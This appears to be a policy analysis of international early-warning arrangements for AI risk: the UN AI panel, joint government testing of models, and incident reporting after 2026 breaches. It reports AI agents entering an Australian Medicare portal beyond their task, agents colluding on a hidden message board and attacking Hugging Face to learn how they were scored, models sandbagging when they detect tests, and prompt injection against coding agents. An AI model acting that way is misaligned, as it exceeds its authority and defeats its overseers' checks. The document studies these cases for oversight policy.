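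The IMF does not publish its Early Warning Exercise briefings, so none of this shows what ministers heard there. *Verslag van de Voorjaarsvergadering 2026 van het IMF* (Heinen, 2026), the Dutch finance minister's report to parliament on the April meetings, covers AI's risks to financial stability but does not mention the exercise. The IMF held a separate AI workshop in December 2025 and published the lessons as *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

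The exercise very likely covered AI in 2026, but by then a private briefing would have told ministers little that they could not read in the news. A warning a year or two earlier would have been more useful, but outsiders cannot check whether the exercise gave one.

### Public findings or private candour

Finance has a better reason for secrecy than ozone does, because a report that a bank may fail can make it fail by causing customers to withdraw their money. Ministers may also speak more honestly about their own weaknesses if nobody is taking notes. Reporting that the ozone layer is thinning doesn't make it thinner, so ozone experts can publish everything. This lets other scientists find their mistakes and makes it awkward for a government to ignore the experts.

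This argument justifies only part of the IMF's secrecy. It is strong for a named bank or a country that is struggling to borrow, but weak for general dangers, as the IMF showed in October 2026 when Georgieva publicly described how an AI crash could spread around the world. A public summary with a confidential annex would probably keep most of the benefit of confidentiality.

Publishing alone would not produce action, however. The climate panel's reports are public too, but governments have no procedure like the Protocol's for turning them into binding cuts. The Protocol's parties know before an assessment begins that they can respond by changing a number in the treaty, and they have already agreed how to vote on the change. Finance ministers who hear a warning about debt or cyber attacks have no such number to change, and would have to persuade their own regulators, parliaments and banks,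 each under different laws.

A modest change to the exercise would be to require each government to reply to a warning within six months, in confidence if necessary, saying what it had done or why it had done nothing. This would not bind anyone to a policy, but someone in each ministry would at least have to read the warning. Governments might send empty answers, or press the IMF to drop awkward topics.

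### Was ozone an easy case?

Sceptics object that the Protocol succeeded because the problem was unusually simple. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Those companies were well placed to sell the replacements. CFCs also have no significant natural source and stay in the air for decades, so a few dozen stations can track them.

Much of this is true, but some of it became true only after governments had acted. In 1987, many refrigerators, car air conditioners and electronics factories had no ready substitute for CFCs. A firm deadline gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and the technology panel kept governments informed about what was working. Electronics firms, for example, found they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. The CFC-11 episode also shows that measuring a gas was harder than it sounds,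 since it took five years before the monitoring network led to an alarm, and the whole source was never located.

The Protocol's harder chemicals are a better test, because governments handled them with the same panels and voting rules. Methyl bromide kills pests in soil, and farmers had no equally good replacement for some crops. Industrialised countries were due to stop using it in 2005 except for critical uses, and American strawberry growers obtained exemptions for another decade. Hydrofluorocarbons warm the climate but do not harm ozone. Governments had proposals for an amendment on them in 2009, agreed on one in 2016 and brought it into force in 2019. The procedure works fastest when substitutes are good and the chemical is already on the list, as the sceptics say, but it produced binding limits in both of these harder cases.

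Frontier AI has few leading producers, as CFCs did, but in other ways it is like the chemicals that were harder to control, or harder still. A company that gives up a dangerous capability may have no substitute that earns as much, and no monitoring station can detect a model from the air. The chemistry of CFC-11 was the same in 2018 as in 1987, so an assessment stayed valid while governments argued about limits, whereas AI models would change before a panel could publish its report.

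## Joint scientific assessment of AI

In 2026 a United Nations scientific panel on AI published its first report less than four months after its members first met. The UN's climate panel takes five to seven years. Much of the difference arises because governments must approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, while the AI panel's report needs only the agreement of its 40 members.

### Who writes, who approves and how often

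The International AI Safety Report is the oldest joint assessment of AI. Britain commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the writers worked on the interim version of May 2024. The British government set the procedures and gave the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record a dissent, but could not block any of the text. Ireland's representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". The writers used only published sources and had no way to use classified or proprietary data.

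The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

The UN General Assembly created its own panel by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must produce one report a year that summarises existing research without recommending policy, and they may also publish shorter "thematic briefs". The resolution limits them to non-military AI, so they cannot assess the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva.

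No government approves what the members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI write. According to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members broadly agree with the findings, but none of them has to endorse every point.

Several governments also run institutes that test AI models. Ten members formed a network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not belong to it. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network publishes no regular assessment of AI's dangers, but its members run joint tests.

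| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Institutes' network | Climate panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | How to test advanced models | Climate change, its effects and remedies |
| Who takes part | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 governments | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Institutes of nine countries and the EU | Scientists and 195 governments |
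| Who approves the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | The institutes taking part | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Interval | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs in between | None fixed | Five to seven years |

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel cites the report for several of its own main points. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

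### What line-by-line approval buys

The climate panel's scientists write a long report from published research, then draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through the summary line by line until nobody objects to the wording. The last such session of the previous cycle, held in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023, ran two days over.

In return, a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it in later negotiations. Pouget and colleagues credit this process with carrying the panel's findings directly into national and international policy. They also mention the accusation that compromise has made some of the panel's predictions about climate impacts too optimistic.

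AI would change a great deal during such a cycle. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, the tasks would become about three times as long in one year and about 1,250 times as long in six. The trend may not last that long. But a panel that started a six-year cycle in mid-2020, just after the language model GPT-3 appeared, would have published its findings in mid-2026.

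In 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN produce a slow, broad report together with governments, and that a separate group of scientists assess the risks of advanced AI every year. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might produce too little information about risk and fail to win governments' support.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries explains why governments settled for a vague resolution on the panel, close to what they had warned against. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and the choice of experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any government influence, and the two sides could not agree on detailed rules. Britain later asked the panel's members to decide among themselves how they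 would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the rules.

As a result, there are two fast reports by independent scientists but no assessment that governments have approved. This is probably better for early warning, because a warning that takes six years to draft comes too late. Independent reports are a weaker basis for binding limits, but governments can agree on limits without approving an assessment line by line. The parties to the ozone treaty did so by agreeing beforehand how they would respond to their experts.

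### What the panel found in July 2026

The panel published its report on 1 July 2026. Its main conclusion was that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The report's FrontierMath figures left out the test's hardest tier. An OpenAI model scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

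Measuring AI is getting harder. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and many tests have become too easy to show which of two very capable models is better. Some models can detect when they are being tested and might then perform below their ability. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to test. In one study, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

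The panel also described how few countries and companies control the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Most governments, including those of rich countries, lack the technical staff to follow what is happening.

The members could not reach a confident conclusion on other matters. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect. AI makes it easier to develop biological weapons, but nobody knows how much it raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The members also counted more than 40 types of rules and other governance instruments, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

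*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems, and that later policies might repeat the omission. The criticism is fair for the definition but less so for the whole report, in which the panel points out that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

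### How governments received it

In February 2026, before the panel had written anything, the United States asked for a recorded vote on its 40 members. The US representative called the panel and the related dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian expert's links to state institutions. America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer. The United States also reportedly declined to back the second International AI Safety Report that month, so its objection was not only to the UN.

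China has been friendlier, but has its own priorities. At the February meeting, its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", meaning help for countries with less AI expertise. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the report prominently when it came out. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This coverage suggests that Beijing is comfortable with the message, but it is not evidence that China will open its own companies' models to outsiders.

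Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "Do not wait", according to The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*. But the dialogue cannot adopt rules. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as an informal, non-negotiating forum with no new money from the UN's regular budget.

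Many of the themes participants converged on concerned unequal access to computing power, data and skills, unsurprisingly, since most of the countries present use frontier models without building any. The chairs noted in September that views on governance still differed on "scope, priorities and institutional forms", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs must try to agree on common priorities before a wider UN review in September 2027. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate at that review, well before the members' terms end in February 2029.

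People are likely to question the panel's independence. Four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. This is one outlet's allegation, but the panel does depend on voluntary funding. Its July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not say what should happen after they do.

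### When several governments test the same models

The institutes run joint tests to find out whether two governments that test the same model will get the same result. By July 2025 the network had held three exercises.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, in November 2024. The testers used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that anyone could download. They examined its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was supposed to rely on a document it had been given. They found that the results could change with small differences in method, such as the wording of an instruction, the amount of randomness in the model's answers, or the way the software picked out the final answer from a longer reply.

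For the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore's institute led testers from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Another AI model graded the replies, and people checked them.

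The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the pattern depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability, judged against human reviewers, also varied. A difference in results between two languages could therefore come from the model, the translation or the grader. Literal translation also caused problems, because a grammatically correct prompt can still describe something that makes no sense locally. In a similar example from the UN panel, safeguards designed for other countries might miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

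The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of hacking ability. This time the institutes used both downloadable and proprietary models. An agent may do better if it gets more attempts, more time or better tools, so testers who allow different amounts can reach different conclusions about the same model. The institutes treated the exercise mainly as a study of testing methods, not as a measurement of what the models could do.

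An earlier test outside the network shows how the choice of challenges and comparison models can affect a result. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published results for o1, an OpenAI model they had tested before its release. The American institute gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private, and found o1 roughly level with the best model in its own comparison. Both results can be correct, but the American result alone would have worried a minister more than the British result alone.

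Governments can probably produce comparable test results if they agree on the tasks, the set-up, the grading instructions and the models used for comparison, but they cannot safely compare results from tests that each designed alone. Similarly, European countries could combine their national assessments of 5G networks because they had all answered the same questions.

The joint tests were also limited in who took part and which models they covered. The United States was not among the listed participants in the second and third exercises, and China was in none of them, so the countries with most of the leading developers took little part. The models in the first two exercises were already public. The United Nations panel describes the network and several other forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

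### The evidence dilemma

The panel calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Governments that act early may burden a useful technology with rules that do not help, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may already have happened.

This is close to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the lack of knowledge about a young technology's effects. The panel adds that AI's abilities may change while researchers are still studying the previous models, and that some mistakes cannot be reversed. Some evidence also arrives slowly. In the case of employment, economists need years of data to separate AI's effect from everything else in a labour market, and careful studies in two countries can still disagree.

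If a harm might be irreversible, governments have good reason to act on weaker evidence than usual, just as a warning office should tolerate more false alarms when a missed danger would do great harm. But this argument does not establish how weak the evidence may be, and a determined official could use it to justify almost any rule. The panel also found that governments lack good evidence about which remedies work, as well as about the dangers, which makes early action harder to defend in one respect.

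### Would faster reports help?

The UN panel has already published a brief between its annual reports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel released its brief about the break-in on 21 September, and the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes it. The panel's members concluded that the agents had pursued a goal their developers did not intend, had the ability to pursue it and worked in an environment that let them. They found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty about one reassuring.

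Two months is very fast for a UN body, and the members could hardly have finished the brief in that time if governments had to approve the text. But the event it analysed was already well known in the field, and METR, an independent evaluation group, had published its own investigation in August. The Council on Foreign Relations also points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

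Frequent updates shorten the time between the discovery of evidence and its publication, but not the time it takes for evidence to reach anyone outside a company. The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks has the same limitation, since the longest delays come before a doctor notices anything unusual.

### Would agreed thresholds help?

Governments could also agree in advance which test results would oblige them to act, such as a finding that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. They would then debate the response while no company's product was at stake, and would act sooner once the evidence arrived.

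Leading developers already have thresholds of this kind and have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed them. But each company defines its own thresholds, and the United Nations panel found no standard tests or outside verification for them. Governments could replace these with a common threshold, but the joint exercises suggest that they would have to specify the whole testing procedure as well as the score. Otherwise, a company or government could choose the set-up that produced the result it wanted.

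Governments would also have to keep replacing the tests. Models learn the answers to old ones, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. A threshold is therefore more useful for requiring a closer look than for proving that a model is safe.

### Would access to unreleased models help?

Testing before release is the only one of these proposals that could give outsiders evidence about a model before the public is exposed to it. The test of o1 shows that this is possible, but OpenAI allowed it voluntarily. A company that dislikes the results can refuse the next test or allow only a few days for it.

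Access also becomes more important as companies hold back their most capable models. If a developer decides a model is too dangerous to release, independent researchers cannot buy access to it, but someone might still steal it and the company's own staff may be using it. Outsiders may then be least able to study the models that governments most need to understand.

The objection that panels depend on what companies disclose is hardest to answer here. The UN panel admits that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety largely depends on the developers' goodwill. A panel that summarises existing research cannot summarise results that a company has kept secret, however independent its chair is and however many countries are involved.

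Some evidence about AI models is available without their developers' help. Researchers can test any model after its release and study downloadable ones in detail. Other companies may have their own evidence of an accident, as Hugging Face did. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can use all of this evidence, and it is enough to inform governments about general trends. But most of it arrives after a model is in use or has caused harm, which is late for a warning.

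A legal right of access would reduce the problem. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, with fines for companies that refuse. Camelli and de Mooij want more than "voluntary disclosure" from companies, so they propose a global evaluation framework with minimum transparency requirements and disclosure thresholds. The framework would cover most frontier models only if the United States and China both accepted it, and neither has shown much interest in letting foreigners inspect its companies.

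A more modest arrangement would let each government's institute test models in its own country and give a confidential summary to the scientists who write the joint reports. Companies would keep their trade secrets, and the scientists could say whether the unpublished results supported the reports' conclusions. Readers in other countries would have to trust these statements, and would have good reason to be wary if the testing institute belonged to a rival. If the institutes used a shared procedure, practised first on public models, these readers would at least know what the testing institute was supposed to have done.

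## AI incident alerts: what governments promised and how warnings travelled in 2026

Governments learn little from joint tests about accidents inside a company's own research programme, so they usually depend on the company to report those accidents. In 2026 an OpenAI model entered an Australian government website, and Australia did not hear about it for 12 weeks. Before Australian officials had asked OpenAI for details, their prime minister's name appeared on an international call for governments to share reports of serious AI incidents.

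### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the published figures and went beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body, then entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without human instruction.

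The website is separate from the systems that handle claims and personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The known harm was therefore small, but the warning took a very long time to arrive.

The times below are Australian and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account, adds the contacts of 15 and 22 September.

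| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The model enters the statistics service |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
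| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York |

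The longest delay was the 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its model had done. As with disease outbreaks, a reporting deadline cannot shorten the time to detection. OpenAI then took another 29 days to write to the agency. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it waited until it had finished investigating so that it could tell the agency everything at once, and that it now accepts it should have sent early results. OpenAI also told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

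The first notice was unreliable despite the delay. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By October, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI was saying that the model had obtained some. A short, provisional message in August would have served Australia better.

Australia caused part of the delay. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Aides then worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. The government had an earlier chance to find out when Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny.

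The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Technical staff confirmed and fixed the software flaw within days, but because officials were unsure how new the incident was, nobody considered early on what it meant for policy. Similarly, Norway's 1994 notice of a rocket launch reached the government in Moscow but not the people who needed it.

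### Hugging Face and the search through old records

OpenAI found the June breach only because of another in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

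Governments elsewhere could read METR's findings in August and the UN panel's brief in September. Both came too late to help anyone respond to the attack, but could help others prepare for the next one.

The break-in also served as a warning to OpenAI, which then reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Australian breach. If the July agents had been stopped at their first attempt, OpenAI might never have looked. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside systems during security tests because someone had mistakenly connected the test environments to the internet. EconoTimes reports that AI agents also read confidential files at Indian businesses during testing.

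These cases suggest that some incidents go unnoticed in companies' records until staff know what to look for. A prompt report from one developer can therefore help others search their own records, even if it comes too late for the first victim. PM&C cites the later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that more incidents are likely.

### A cryptographic warning, with Washington first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum"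 standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

On 2 December, before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). The United States also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat.

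Of the three warnings, this one came closest to full early warning. It reached officials who could act, a second government confirmed that the discovery was genuine, and a remedy already existed. The NSA could tell network managers what to do without explaining how the weakness worked. Officials would have no such ready-made instruction to give for an outbreak of a disease without a vaccine, or for a model that its developer cannot reliably control.

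But who was warned early also depended on which governments the companies and Washington trusted. Britain probably heard early because both companies are American and Britain has a long intelligence partnership with the United States. It is unclear which other governments Washington told before 5 December. Countries that heard only from the public statement use much of the same cryptography and had less time to prepare.

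A government that learns of a weakness first may also have reasons to keep it secret, as the NSA reportedly did with the flaw that WannaCry exploited. There is no evidence that it has done so with these discoveries, and its notice of 2 December suggests that it hasn't. Still, a company that reports only to its own government lets that government decide who else should know.

The companies' vagueness protected users but encouraged speculation. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that one standard used in online finance was safe. An official list of unaffected systems might have calmed people sooner, but each entry would also have helped attackers narrow their search.

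### What the Call for Control asks for

Governments had already promised to share more about such incidents. Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The number of countries had reached 21 when the Netherlands published it the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call remains open to other leaders.

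The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Its most ambitious request is that members of the United Nations "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

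A capability threshold would in principle allow an earlier warning than a harm threshold. Governments could meet once a model had become able to do something dangerous, before anyone had used it that way. But the Call does not specify the thresholds or who would decide whether a model had crossed one. The joint tests by national institutes show how much that decision can depend on the details of the test.

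The Call also does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an office to receive reports. Australia was among the first signatories, two days after Albanese's office had learned of the Medicare breach, but the Call did not specify where officials could send a report to share it with the other signatories.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Most of the leading developers are based in the first two, so the Call initially covered many of the countries that might be harmed but few of those with the information. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates did sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

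### What the Paris Declaration adds

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Britain, France and Japan did sign a second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The other six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

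Having companies as signatories is the main advance on the Call, because they usually learn of incidents first. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, and their systems were on opposite sides of the July break-in. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to make it possible to shut models down during training and internal use as well as after release. Covering training and internal use matters because neither the Medicare breach nor the one at Hugging Face came from a product in ordinary public use.

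The text also covers a broad range of reports, including serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". A developer could therefore give warning before anyone is hurt, which many existing reporting laws do not require. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers too, which could reveal information that a company's managers would rather keep quiet.

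The commitment is much weaker on how governments would share warnings. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but on sharing incident reports they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements. They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves them free to decide that it would not. The declaration sets no deadline, lists no contacts and includes no penalty for staying silent.

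The United States and China did not sign, and Australia, Germany, India and the European Commission are also missing from the Paris list, as are Google, Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers. The United States and China had agreed in September on their own alert channel, but they have not published what would trigger an alert or how the channel is staffed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

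The cryptographic discovery became public 26 days after the Paris signing. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to share timely information about serious threats, but the first government they told, the United States, had not signed. This does not necessarily break the declaration, which doesn't specify the order in which governments should be told. The companies may have had good reason to start with Washington, since American agencies write many of the standards involved. But the declaration had given the other signatories no agreed route for receiving a warning.

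### The reporting rules that already exist

Some rules are more exact than either statement. The table gives their main terms.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Whether reports reach other governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | They go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
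| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The national authority must tell the European Commission |
| OECD reporting framework | An incident that someone chooses to record | None | Only if the user shares the record |
| OECD incident monitor | A news report | None | Anyone can read it |
| California's SB 53 | Listed incidents, mostly after death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state may pass reports to the federal government |
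| Australia | No AI-specific duty yet | None yet | Undecided |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

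The separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, does not yet apply in practice. The EU postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that sets more precise deadlines for the reporting duty for general-purpose models. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. It can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the Medicare breach, a report would have been due by about 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia.

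However, that report would have gone to Brussels. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but does not oblige it to warn a country outside the EU. It is also doubtful that the duty covered this case, because the model was internal and the website was in Australia. Europe's 24-hour rule under NIS2 would not have produced a warning either, because it applies to the organisation whose systems are affected, and in June that organisation did not know that anything had happened.

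California's law is more directly relevant to OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. But the Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably did not meet most of the law's triggers. Even without harm, a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A prosecutor might argue that this clause covers an escaped agent, but the argument would be weak for one that escaped while looking for figures on skin medicines. New York has passed a law with a shorter reporting limit of 72 hours, due to apply from January 2027.

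China has some of the shortest deadlines for reporting cyber incidents in general. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report larger incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. Under these rules, as under NIS2, a government mainly learns about incidents on networks in its own territory. The Chinese rules give foreign victims no right to notification from the Chinese government.

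In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for making incident reports comparable, so that governments that use it can combine their reports. It has 29 fields for details such as what happened, when, and how severe the harm was. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. The framework is voluntary and does not require anyone to send a report.

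The OECD's monitor uses software to help gather incidents from the news, as WHO's EIOS does for outbreaks. It also records hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* links to one of its entries from October 2026, on agents that had escaped their test environments. Officials can use the monitor to see trends and learn of foreign cases. But it could not have alerted Australia to the Medicare breach before Australia or OpenAI made it public, because until then there was no news to gather.

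Australia may be the next to set a deadline. PM&C recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misbehaviour by models as well as cyber incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but this one commits it only to considering mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

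### Why voluntary reports may not be enough

All these arrangements depend on developers noticing an incident and recognising that it matters. PM&C says developers have the clearest view of what their models can do and how they behave. Governments can monitor their own websites, but Services Australia did not notice the June intruder, and an official in another country would have had even less information.

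In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups in the United States wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss of control over unreleased models, and that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). The letter gives little detail to support the first claim, but the Medicare timeline gives it some support, because OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks while the website's operator did not know that the site had a flaw to fix.

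A legal duty to report would also help companies that want to be open. The first developer to admit a breach attracts bad publicity, while a rival that says nothing may avoid it. If all developers had to report, an honest one would suffer less by comparison. South Africa faced the same problem when it reported Omicron, but a government can impose a rule on its own companies more easily than WHO can impose one on governments.

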